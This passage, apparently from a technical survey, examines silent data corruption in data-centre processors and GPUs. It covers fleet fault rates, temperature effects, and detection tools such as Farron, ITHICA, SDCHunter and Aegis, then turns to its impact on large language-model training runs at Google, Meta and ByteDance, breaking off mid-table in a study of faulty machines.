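All the data types tested were vulnerable, and more of the faulty processors corrupted floating-point numbers than any other type. Most of the flipped bits in floating-point numbers were in the fraction, so the errors were usually small. In 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% of errors changed the value by less than 0.02%. In 32-bit ones, about 80% changed it by less than 5%. Errors in 32-bit integers were easier to notice, since 40% of them changed the value by more than 100%. Software that looks only for implausibly large numbers would miss most of the floating-point errors.

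Temperature had a strong effect on some processors. On six of the 27, the frequency of errors *f* rose exponentially with the core temperature *T*:

log₁₀ *f* = *a* + *bT*

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the processor and the test, so each extra degree multiplies the error rate by the same factor. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which is well within its normal range. Several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors.

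Heat also explained some puzzling results. One faulty core gave wrong answers only when its neighbours were busy, because the cores shared cooling. Another processor failed a test only if a more demanding test had warmed it up first. Some errors became rarer after an update to the test software, even though the tests had not changed, because the new version ran more efficiently and generated less heat.

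In Alibaba's detailed logs for tens of thousands of its processors, 560 of the 633 test programs (88%) never detected an error. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a system called Farron, which gives more time to tests that have found faults before and warms up the processor first. It also slows down the workload if a processor runs unusually hot. On six faulty processors, Farron cut a round of testing from 10.55 hours to 1.02 and detected more of the known errors. Because it gives less time to tests that have never found anything, it may miss a new kind of fault that only those tests would detect.

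### From faulty processors to corrupted programs

A survey counts each faulty processor once, whether it corrupts thousands of programs a day or only one a month. Gizopoulos explains in Computer Architecture Today that the number of wrong results depends on how often a chip runs programs that use its defective part, and on whether the defect is active at the time. He adds that failure rates are valuable trade secrets, so companies have little reason to publish them.

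Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, a study by the University of Athens and Meta, offer a way to estimate the number of corrupted program runs. For a faulty core that runs one program repeatedly, the expected number due to one arithmetic unit, such as a multiplier, is

(*t* / *T*) × *P*(fault) × *P*(SDC)

where *t* is the total running time and *T* is the length of one run. *P*(fault) is the probability that the core's fault lies in this unit, and *P*(SDC) is the probability that such a fault silently corrupts the program's output. Adding up the results for all the units gives the total for one faulty core. Multiplying this by the number of faulty cores gives the total for the fleet.

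Suppose a fleet has one million cores, one in 1,000 is faulty, and each core runs a ten-second program 8,640 times a day. If the multiplier has a 30% chance of containing the fault, and a fault there has a 5% chance of corrupting the output, each faulty core produces an average of about 130 corrupted runs a day, and the fleet produces about 130,000. If the chance of corruption is 0.05% instead of 5%, the fleet's total falls to about 1,300, even though the number of faulty cores is the same.

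To estimate *P*(SDC), Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 faulty chips across five processor designs. In each chip, they fixed the output of one logic gate at 0 or 1 and ran 30 programs to the end, testing 3,000 faults in each arithmetic unit. Faults in the integer adders were the least likely to cause silent errors. Programs use these adders to compute memory addresses and to decide which instruction comes next, so a wrong sum often causes a crash. Results from vector units usually go straight into a program's data, and faults there caused silent errors several orders of magnitude more often. In Meta's tests of real processors, vector units were also the worst and integer adders the least harmful.

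The simulation gives an upper bound on these error rates, because a permanently stuck gate is more severe than many real defects. Chatzopoulos and colleagues also assume that every gate is equally likely to be defective, which makes a multiplier about 30 times more likely to contain the fault than an adder. Meta keeps its defect rates confidential, so *Veritas* compares processor designs but does not report how many programs go wrong. One design had 22% fewer faulty chips than another in Meta's fleet, but an estimated 19% or so more corrupted runs. That design has more of the vulnerable vector and floating-point units.

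Mitra and colleagues measured how often known faulty processors on two Google platforms gave wrong outputs in a large set of tests. The median was 820,000 errors per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. At Alibaba, more than half of the failing combinations of processor and test produced over one error a minute. Most of this gap probably comes from the method, since Alibaba repeated only tests that a processor had already failed. Google's figure is a better guide to how a fault might look to someone running varied software, who would see isolated errors weeks apart.

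### Crashes as a sign of silent errors

Operators can also find faulty processors by looking at where crashes occur. Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for unusual patterns of exceptions, the errors that interrupt an application, tied to a single core. It needs no test programs and takes no time from the servers' work. Meta reports that the tool outperforms test-based methods by 41% across different processor designs, applications and data centres. Meta's post does not define the measure, so the figure may not mean that the tool finds 41% more faulty machines.

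Google uses a similar rule for crashes of the operating-system kernel. For example, it may suspect a core if at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes in a 30-day period occur on that core, with at least five crashes in three or more functions. A software bug would normally cause crashes on several cores but in the same function. Further tests showed that over 70% of the cores singled out this way produced silent errors. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest needed an expert's judgement.

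On one widely used Google platform, this kind of detective work found more defective machines than any other method. Each line of the table counts only machines that the methods above it had missed:

| How Google found the defective machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before live work | 12% |
| Tests during the machine's service | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
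| Checks built into users' software | 10% |

Of the defective machines Google identified, 88% had already started work, compared with only 10% of the faulty processors Alibaba identified. The figures are not directly comparable, because Alibaba counted only processors that failed its tests, while Google included machines with defects that cause crashes but no silent errors. The other 12% of Google's machines were found in testing that lasted only a few days. Even so, Google's result suggests that an operator who relies on tests alone will leave many defective machines in service.

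Crash analysis cannot find a fault that never causes a crash. In the *Veritas* simulations, faults in vector and floating-point units mostly corrupted data without stopping the program from finishing. Crash analysis may therefore be most likely to miss the faults that are most likely to produce silent errors.

### Turning ordinary programs into tests

Google's standard tests typically check only the final result of a calculation, so they miss any error that the program masks along the way. Vavelidou and colleagues at Stanford and Google built ITHICA, a tool that adds checks throughout a program by running individual instructions twice and comparing the results. This works because a faulty processor often gives different results for the same calculation. In 24% of the errors detected on 14 faulty servers studied in detail, both results were wrong but different from each other.

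The team ran ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined as suspicious or already confirmed as defective. Within the same test programs, ITHICA's checks identified 89 faulty servers, 39% more than the 64 found by the standard checks, but missed six that the standard checks caught. ITHICA found another 11 by adding checks to typical data-centre programs that could not otherwise have served as tests, which brought its total to 100. These results do not give the rate of faulty servers across Google's fleet, because other tests, crashes or complaints had already flagged the servers tested.

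Twenty of the servers were confirmed cases that had each failed at least one earlier test. Six of them never failed again under ITHICA or Google's standard test program, although the team tested each server for more than 2,000 hours. A survey that used only these tests would have classified all six as healthy.

Faults were also hard to reproduce by running the failing instruction alone. The team repeated the instruction with its original inputs for 100 hours on each core, and only one of the servers produced an error. The others produced errors only when the preceding instructions were run too. Chip makers and operators who test each instruction separately could therefore miss most of these faults.

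These results also cast doubt on some of Alibaba's conclusions about which circuits fail. Wang and colleagues identified suspect instructions partly by finding the ones that failing tests used most. But in 13 of 22 cases that Vavelidou and colleagues examined, the only program that revealed the fault was not the one that used the failing instruction most. Vavelidou and colleagues also found that 44% of 93 faulty servers made errors in more than one type of instruction. A wrong vector result may come from a defect elsewhere in the chip, so Alibaba's survey is better evidence about which calculations go wrong than about which circuits are defective.

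Recent work often calls for varied tests. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large server fleet, also recommends continuous testing with many complex programs.

### Why the rates differ

The companies' definitions explain part of the difference between their rates:

| Company | Faulty processors per million | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
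| Google | About 1,000; from 318 to 1,857 on 11 platforms | Processors that silently gave a wrong output when running a correct program |
| Meta | About 1,000 | Devices that gave a wrong result at least once, in a test or in live work |
| Alibaba | 361; from 8 to 929 for nine processor designs | Processors whose fault the manufacturer confirmed |

Alibaba's definition is the strictest and requires the manufacturer to confirm the fault. Manufacturers often cannot reproduce a customer's fault, so this requirement may exclude some faulty processors. The rate is much higher under a broader definition that includes processors that only crash or report errors. Google estimates that, by this definition, about 5,000 processors per million have defects that escaped manufacturing tests, while the industry expects between 100 and 500.

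The reported rates also depend on the length and quality of testing. Google's rates are totals since each platform entered service, so its older processors have had more time to fail. Its tests have improved, but they are still immature for some platforms, where a low rate may only reflect poor testing. Neither Google nor Alibaba found that newer generations were more reliable. Rates vary more between processor designs within each company than overall rates do between the two companies. The one-in-1,000 figure could therefore be far too high or far too low for a particular processor.

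People who make and test chips disagree about how many of these processors were faulty from the start. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* puts the share at about 80%. The experts it quotes, many of whom work for companies that sell test equipment or chip-design software, blame timing faults caused by slow transistors and poor connections. A slight delay may do no harm on a short path through the circuit but cause an error on a long one. Google's evidence suggests that later deterioration plays a larger role. Of the chips it returned to manufacturers, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed, and another 28% had defects that those tests could not detect.

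The one-in-1,000 figure counts faulty processors that operators caught over several years, most of which they removed from service, so it is also not the number in use on a given day. In a new batch of 1,000 processors with this fault rate, the chance that at least one is or will become faulty is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. At Alibaba's rate, it is about 30%. For a fleet that has already been tested, the chance depends on how many faulty processors the tests missed.

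A survey gives only a lower bound on the number of faulty processors because the number it misses is unknown. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms, which would raise the count, are possible, but confirmation by the manufacturer reduces that risk. Missed faults are harder to rule out. Some of Alibaba's faulty processors gave wrong results only when several threads competed for the same data in complicated ways, and none of the 633 test programs reproduced those conditions.

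## Silent errors in production training clusters

Server operators count faulty processors, but developers of large AI models have mostly counted how often silent errors disrupt a training run. Dividing that count by the run's GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) gives a rate for comparing runs of different sizes, although developers do not all count the same thing.

### Early counts from Google and Meta

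*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, gave an early indication of how often SDC affects large training runs. Google trained the largest model in several data centres on TPUv4 accelerators, which it designed itself, and its engineers expected SDC to affect training "every week or two" at that scale. This figure was expected rather than counted, and it can't be converted to a rate per chip because Google did not publish the number of chips. The engineers used deterministic replay to isolate wrong calculations, ran SDC tests on idle machines and kept spare machines ready to take over.

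*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter model was interrupted 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. It attributed six of the other 419 to SDC, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). The run used 16,384 GPUs for a total of about 21.2 million GPU-hours, so it averaged one interruption attributed to SDC per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one every nine days.

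Meta classed SDC as a "suspected" hardware problem, so it was the engineers' best explanation for the six cases, but the chip faults were not confirmed. The count also includes only errors that stopped the run, so it would exclude a slightly wrong gradient that left the training loss looking normal.

### ByteRobust and replay in groups

The most detailed public accounts come from ByteDance, which trains language models on clusters of around 10,000 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures, removes suspect machines and restarts the job. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, few of them large, it recorded 148 incidents in which a value became NaN. Jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had four NaN incidents in one month, and the engineers traced three to infrastructure and one to users' code.

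Zheng and colleagues cite the same study's count of 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months alongside Google's and Meta's SDC figures. That count provides little evidence about SDC, because 5,506 of the incidents were jobs that hung and 442 were slowdowns. The remaining 148 were the NaN cases.

When a run fails without an obvious cause, ByteRobust first runs the chip maker's diagnostics and network tests, then restarts the job, then undoes recent changes to the training code. For a NaN, it also has every machine run one training step of a small reference model on fixed inputs and checks that the outputs match bit for bit. If the problem persists, it replays the job in groups of machines, a step that only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs reached.

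The replay uses two different groupings. Suppose a cluster has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty:

1. ByteRobust forms six groups of four consecutive machines and replays a smaller version of the job on each. The group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong.
2. It regroups the machines by their remainder on division by six and replays the job again. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong.
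3. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

This takes two rounds regardless of the cluster's size, but it works only if the fault appears in both, and some faults don't. In one case the errors depended on the data type, and Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the faulty hardware.

### Twenty-three faulty GPUs

ByteDance presented two further studies in July 2026 at OSDI, an operating systems conference. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed SDC, of which 10 had failed stress tests that used production workloads and 13 were found during training. Burn-in tests before deployment caught 25% of cases. Another 25% appeared within the first two months after deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment.

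Some of the errors crashed the job and looked exactly like programming mistakes. One involved a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The software counts the tokens bound for each expert and reserves space for them. A faulty GPU miscalculated while assigning the tokens, and the job stopped several lines of code later because two tables had different shapes. In another case, a GPU got the remainder of a division wrong. The result should have been a position in the model's vocabulary table, but it fell outside the table, and the program crashed when it tried to read from there. In both cases, the error message led engineers to correct code.

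Other errors let training continue. In one run the loss spiked, and the engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, for ten runs in all. The spike appeared in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and in the later runs it came at completely different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same point. The clean third and fourth runs made the engineers suspect hardware. If each run had a 60% chance of a spike, the first restart would have been clean 40% of the time, and an engineer who saw that might have concluded that the problem was gone.

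The faults were also selective about the calculation. Only four of the 23 GPUs first went wrong in an ordinary matrix multiplication. Another four did so in a mixture-of-experts operation, three in attention (the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another) and the rest in various smaller operations. Zheng and colleagues tested the four with matrix errors in different number formats:

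| GPU | General-purpose cores, 32-bit | General-purpose cores, 64-bit | Matrix units, bfloat16 and float16 | Matrix units, TF32 and 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

All four gave correct products in bfloat16, the format most used in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for higher precision fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. A test result in one format is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same chip.

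Apart from the wrong answers, the faulty GPUs looked healthy. Their error registers, performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures matched those of good GPUs, and their memory error counts were unrelated to the SDC. The code that engineers added to record intermediate results could also hide the fault. Two GPUs made fewer errors with it running, probably because the extra work altered the timing inside the chip.

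Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had first revealed a GPU's error and measured the share of replays that went wrong. Across GPUs, this share ranged from 100% to 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. At one replay a second, 100 million replays would take more than three years on one GPU, so the lowest rates probably refer to repeats of a short operation, not of a whole training step. A step contains many such operations, so a fault that looks very rare by this measure can still disturb a run.

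### SDCHunter

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find the GPU behind an anomaly by repeating the real training job. The method requires training to be deterministic, as it was at Adept, so the engineers fixed the random numbers, the order of additions on each GPU and the order in which machines combine their gradients. These settings stay on throughout normal training and change the time per step by less than 0.01%.

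After an alarm, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves and runs both from the same checkpoint on the same data. Large models are usually divided into pipeline stages, which are blocks of layers on different GPUs. SDCHunter computes a short fingerprint of each result passed between stages and compares the fingerprints from the two halves. If they differ, it runs a third copy on spare machines if needed to identify which half is wrong. It then removes the suspicious group, and training resumes on the remaining machines. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps and takes less than an hour.

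SDCHunter searches for the individual GPU offline, while training continues. It repeats the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, fingerprints the output of every layer, and identifies the faulty GPU as the one that produced the first difference. Doing this for the whole cluster would be too slow, since checking every operation makes a job take almost eight times as long.

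ByteDance used SDCHunter to identify 40 faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues compared it with other checks, both on known faulty GPUs and on errors that they injected into training:

| Check | Known faulty GPUs detected | Injected errors detected | Average delay before detection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradient | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 steps | None |
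| Limits on the optimiser's running statistics | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Comparing every intermediate value | 100% | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

SDCHunter's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the known faulty GPUs appear to be largely the ones it had found. The 91% for injected errors is a better guide. The result for the loss is even more useful, because engineers watch the loss most closely. Only about one injected error in six showed up in it, and then only after more than 100 steps.

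SDCHunter has two limits that matter for detecting deliberate errors. It starts only after a person or a system has noticed an anomaly, and it needs a healthy copy for comparison, so it cannot detect an error that every copy shares. Zheng and colleagues consider such an error unlikely because faulty GPUs are rare and fail independently.

### The checksum identity

Aegis, the system that Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance, does not wait for an anomaly. It checks calculations while the model trains. For matrix products it uses the checksum test, which compares row sums. The identity behind the test is

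(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives the same results, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty unit returns 44 instead of 43, the second row adds up to 94, which doesn't match 93. If the unit also returns 49 instead of 50, the two errors cancel and the check passes, though independent faults are unlikely to cancel exactly.

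Rounding makes it hard in practice to detect errors by checking sums. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and storing an entry of that size changes it by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such entries, positive and negative, rounding typically shifts the sum by about 37 even on a healthy chip, enough to hide an error of 10 in a single entry. A threshold strict enough to catch that error would cause constant false alarms, and loosening it to avoid them would let most errors through.

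Aegis avoids most of this by adding up the row before the final rounding. The matrix units in modern accelerators multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit format, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Before that rounding, neighbouring numbers in the same range are about 0.00003 apart. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded values to detect them as reliably. In production, the rounded checksums located no faulty GPUs. The earlier sum still cannot reveal an error in the final rounding, which happens after it.

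Lei and colleagues found a similar identity for attention. Attention multiplies a matrix of weights P by a matrix of values V to give an output O, and each row of P adds up to 1. During training, the gradient for V is dV = PᵀdO, where dO is the gradient for the output and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Adding up the columns gives

**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

because P**1** = **1**. The column sums of dV and dO must therefore agree. This takes very little computation, and it also covers earlier steps, since an error in computing P usually means that its rows no longer add up to 1.

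### How Aegis senses and verifies

Even a good checksum leaves some doubt about whether an error occurred, so Aegis works in two stages. A sensor runs alongside training and saves the most suspicious row and its inputs when a checksum difference exceeds a threshold that adapts to recent rounding noise. A verifier later repeats that part of the calculation and reports SDC only if the result differs from the original. It runs mainly when a GPU would otherwise be idle, for example while waiting for data from another pipeline stage.

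Aegis also applies the partial check that Elsen and colleagues had suggested, which compares intermediate results with the versions that training software recomputes to save memory. It XORs all the bits of each version into a short fingerprint and compares the two fingerprints. Any mismatch proves an error, so there is no threshold to set. One comparison at the end of a chain of operations checks the whole chain.

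Both methods seem liable to miss a fault that always gives the same wrong answer for the same inputs, because the check may repeat the error. Recomputation normally takes place on the GPU that did the original calculation, and the Aegis verifier apparently repeats suspicious rows there too, since Aegis sends no additional data between GPUs. The repeated row might run on a different part of the chip, which would expose the fault, but this isn't guaranteed. Lei and colleagues report that every error they observed was non-deterministic, meaning that the same program didn't always fail on the same GPU. This may partly reflect the method, which is best at catching intermittent errors.

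A separate warning system compares GPUs doing the same operation. It raises an alert if, for instance, the checksum difference on one GPU is a million times larger than on most of the others. That could expose a consistent fault in one GPU, provided the error is large.

### What Aegis found

During 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN. The other 15 corrupted a model's training without triggering any alarm in the training software. Aegis found 12 incidents by comparing recomputed results and six through checksums and warnings. The checksums had fewer chances to catch errors because ByteDance applied them only to a sample of operations to save time.

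Other checks found one more faulty GPU, which had made its error in a part of the model that Aegis did not cover. Lei and colleagues also occasionally repeated whole training jobs and found that the losses matched. They take this as evidence that Aegis missed little, though Zheng and colleagues' tests suggest that the loss is a poor detector of small errors.

One of the faults was in the matrix circuits, which do most of the computation in training. A faulty GPU produced a matrix of 768 by 2,048 entries with errors in a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four. Lei and colleagues traced the errors to a single execution unit, one of many similar blocks in the GPU. Its matrix circuits gave wrong results for the bfloat16 multiply-accumulate instruction, while the general-purpose circuits in the same block gave correct results for the same inputs. This case shows that bfloat16 errors do occur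 in production, although Zheng and colleagues found none in the four GPUs they tested by number format.

Another fault was in memory. One GPU at ByteDance saved a number and later read it back with one bit changed, and ECC did not detect the change. ECC therefore does not always rule out memory as a source of silent errors, contrary to Zheng and colleagues' view.

Lei and colleagues give an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for one faulty GPU but do not say what it is a rate of. They repeated the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw three different wrong values, so the error rate per multiplication was at least three in a million. At 2 × 10⁻⁹ per multiplication, the expected number of errors would be only about 0.002. The published figure must therefore refer to something smaller, possibly a single entry of the matrix, and it is not comparable with the replay rates from Zheng and colleagues.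 The engineers also trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a history of SDC, and one run diverged from the rest.

### Later disclosures by Google and Meta

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's next approach. In earlier large runs, engineers had sometimes needed many hours to detect and locate machines with SDC, and then had to redo many possibly corrupted steps. The new system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. It usually identifies a faulty accelerator within a few minutes of its first intermittent errors.

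The system repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption, which is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. Google did not publish the number of steps or chips, so the rate per chip-hour cannot be calculated. As at Meta, the figure leaves out errors too small to make a step look suspicious.

Meta published a second, larger count in early 2026. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of training on about 32,000 GPUs. The category "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption" accounts for 37, or 5.5%, compared with 1.4% for Llama 3. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven host machines, so each machine interrupted training more than five times on average. Finding the cause took several hours to several days.

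In one of these cases, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. All 32 belonged to a single expert in one layer. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and used diagnostic tools to confirm that the server was faulty. They were fortunate that the error was so large and concentrated, because a 1% change in 32 parameters would have been almost impossible to notice.

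Meta now also runs a deterministic training job on individual servers and compares the resulting checkpoints, much as Adept did. Meta turns off certain optimisations in the attention calculation to make the job repeatable. Three of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues studied most closely had faults that appeared in FlashAttention, a widely used optimised version of attention, so a test that changes this code may not trigger such faults.

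### Incident rates per GPU-hour

Meta did not say how long its 32,000-GPU training lasted, but it gives an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server has eight GPUs, 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days and 57 million GPU-hours. The table uses this estimate:

| Source | Scale | Events | GPU-hours per event | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 6 | 3.5 million | Interruptions attributed to SDC |
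| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours, in jobs of around 10,000 GPUs | 18 | 1.9 million | Incidents that Aegis identified |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs for an estimated 74 days | 37 | About 1.5 million | Interruptions from numerical errors, traced to seven hosts |

At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a silent data corruption incident about every eight days. Llama 3's training run averaged one every nine days on 16,384 GPUs. Together, these rates suggest roughly one incident a week for runs of this size, which is also what Google expected in 2023.

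The agreement is partly accidental, because Meta counted interruptions and ByteDance counted wrong results, most of which did not interrupt training. ByteDance had only three visible failures, or one per 11.7 million GPU-hours, so SDC disrupted Llama 3 about three times as often. ByteDance had stress-tested its GPUs before training and removed the ones that failed, which would lower its rate. Aegis may also have caught some faulty GPUs before they caused visible failures.

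If Llama 3 had the same ratio of silent to visible incidents as ByteDance, there would have been 30 unnoticed incidents in addition to its six interruptions. This is only an illustration, since the ratio may be quite different on other hardware. The difference between Llama 3's rate and ByteDance's may also be due to chance. If interruptions occur at random, a count of only six is compatible with a long-run average of between about two and 13 in 54 days.

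ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs but did not publish the total number it used. If its 35 million GPU-hours came from a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which would have run for 146 days, 1.3 in every 1,000 GPUs were faulty. That is close to the one per 1,000 that Meta reports for its devices. If the jobs ran on several clusters, the share would be lower.

### How many faulty GPUs standard tests detect

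Standard diagnostic tools detect between 20% and 70% of faulty GPUs, according to published figures. Zheng and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tools detected 30% of their known faulty GPUs, and the stress test GPU-Burn detected 20%. A program that searches for inputs likely to expose faults detected the most, at 37.5%. They conclude that such tests miss more than 60% of faulty devices.

Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for the standard diagnostics, a figure that Wan and colleagues reported for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool in ByteDance's clusters. In Lei and colleagues' own evaluation, the chip maker's tests detected only two of eight faulty machines, while Aegis detected all eight in ten training runs on each. They attribute the lower rate to the strict tests these GPUs had passed before entering the cluster, which had already removed any with easily detected faults.

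All of these figures come from the same company, so differences in hardware between operators don't explain why they vary. The share of faulty GPUs that a tool detects depends mainly on which GPUs are in the sample. A tool may detect 70% of the faulty GPUs in an untested group but only 25% of those that remain after screening. Neither percentage counts faulty GPUs that every method missed. The lower figures apply to an operator whose GPUs have all passed such tests.

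### Ageing and manufacturing defects

ByteDance's GPUs also provide evidence on whether silent errors come from ageing, as Zheng and colleagues argue, or from test escapes, as Mitra and colleagues argue. Mitra and colleagues find too many test escapes in every type of data-centre compute chip.

The timing of the incidents that Aegis detected fits existing defects somewhat better than steady ageing, which would have kept producing new ones. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, a drop that Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. The evidence is weak, though. If 18 independent incidents occurred at a constant rate, at least 13 would fall in the first half about 5% of the time, and these were not all independent because some GPUs failed repeatedly.

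*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* attributes most SDC in training to latent defects, which are present from the start but cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. This explanation fits both views, since Google would call such a chip a manufacturing defect and ByteDance would call it an ageing chip. The date of the first detected error cannot show whether a chip was defective from the start. After Lei and colleagues rebooted one GPU with a known fault, it passed every offline test, but the errors returned a month later. Anyone who began observing it after the reboot would have recorded a healthy GPU that failed after a month of use.

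### Spread through gradients and checkpoints

Wan and colleagues point out that averaging gradients, which spreads an error to every machine, also hides its source. A NaN spreads this way but is easy to notice, because any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, and the whole model may be unusable within a step. Meta describes runs in which errors within the normal range accumulate and the model stops improving, although training appears to progress.

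Zheng and colleagues estimated the number of corrupted checkpoints, and the cost of recovery, for faults that visibly disturb the loss at different rates:

| Share of steps with a visible error | Steps until one is likely to appear | Corrupted checkpoints | Extra training, as a share of the full run | Computation for diagnosis, as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
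| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

The last column assumes that engineers look for the fault by replaying the job, as ByteRobust does. The computation this takes is inversely proportional to how often the error occurs. If the error occurs in one step out of 10,000, finding a single faulty GPU would take almost as much computation as training three complete models, so an operator would have to give up long before finding it.

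### Time lost to the search for software bugs

Before they had SDCHunter, ByteDance's engineers often lost days or weeks by looking for software bugs first, but they had good reasons to do so. Software bugs are far more common than faulty hardware, training code changes constantly, and unusual data or unstable settings can also cause a spike in the loss.

Methods for locating a fault are also unreliable when the error is intermittent. Meta describes a binary search that repeats a short training job on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. With 16,384 GPUs, 14 halvings isolate a single GPU, but only if the error reappears whenever the faulty GPU takes part. If the error appears 60% of the time, as in ByteDance's ten runs, a single test of the half containing the faulty GPU will miss it 40% of the time.

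Deterministic training has shortened diagnosis to under an hour at ByteDance and a few minutes at Google. It has done less to shorten the time before the first symptom. In ByteDance's tests, the 16% of injected errors that showed up in the loss took an average of 127 steps to do so. At Meta, where a normal training step takes about 20 seconds according to Salpekar and colleagues, 127 steps would take about 42 minutes.

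Continuous checks such as Aegis can detect an error within the step that produces it, but they do not always lead to a confirmed fault. One GPU at ByteDance triggered six warnings in one month. Lei and colleagues considered it highly suspicious, but none of their offline diagnostic tools could reproduce an error on it.

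## Experiments on machines known to be faulty

At ByteDance, 15 of the 18 incidents that Aegis identified raised no alarm in the training software. Nobody could tell how those errors affected the finished model, because there was no error-free copy of the run to compare it with. Such a comparison requires a faulty machine, a healthy one and training that repeats exactly. Jeffrey Ma of Harvard University and three researchers at Amazon Web Services had all three, and they report their experiments in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*.

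### Pairing faulty machines with healthy ones

The team had temporary access to 15 machines, each with several accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. The provider stresses the computing units and the links between chips, then trains a small language model and compares the outputs with stored correct values. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine. Some of the 15 had passed at first and failed only after being used in training.

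Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both simultaneously. They used the XLA compiler to fix the order of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy machines gave identical results for the same computation. Any difference within a pair therefore came from silent data corruption, not rounding.

Errors accumulate, which makes them hard to count. After its first wrong result, a faulty machine works with different numbers from its partner, so a later difference may be a consequence of the first error and not a new one. The team dealt with this by copying correct values from the healthy machine to the faulty one, at a different point in each experiment:

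| What the experiment measured | What the team copied to the faulty machine | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in single blocks of the model | The output of every block | 16 layers, 4,500 steps of 16 text sequences |
| Error in the gradient at each step | All the weights, after every step | 32 layers, 2,500 steps of 256 sequences |
| Effect on the whole run | Nothing | 32 layers, 2,500 steps of 256 sequences |

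A block here is either the attention part of a layer or its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The team checked both the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The 32-layer model was about the size of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. All comparisons ran on the healthy machine so that faulty circuits could not affect them.

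### Errors in single blocks

For each block, Ma and colleagues measured the share of output values that differed from the healthy machine's. They also measured how wrong those values were, using the relative error

|*y*′ − *y*| / |*y*|

where *y* is the correct value and *y*′ the faulty one. They averaged this over the wrong values in a block's output and recorded the worst case across accelerators, layers and steps. The table shows seven of the 15 machines. Its last column comes from the gradient experiment:

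| Machine | Wrong values, in the worst type of block | Highest average relative error | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 7,680 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 1.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 330 million | 3.8 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 1.0 | 0.4% |
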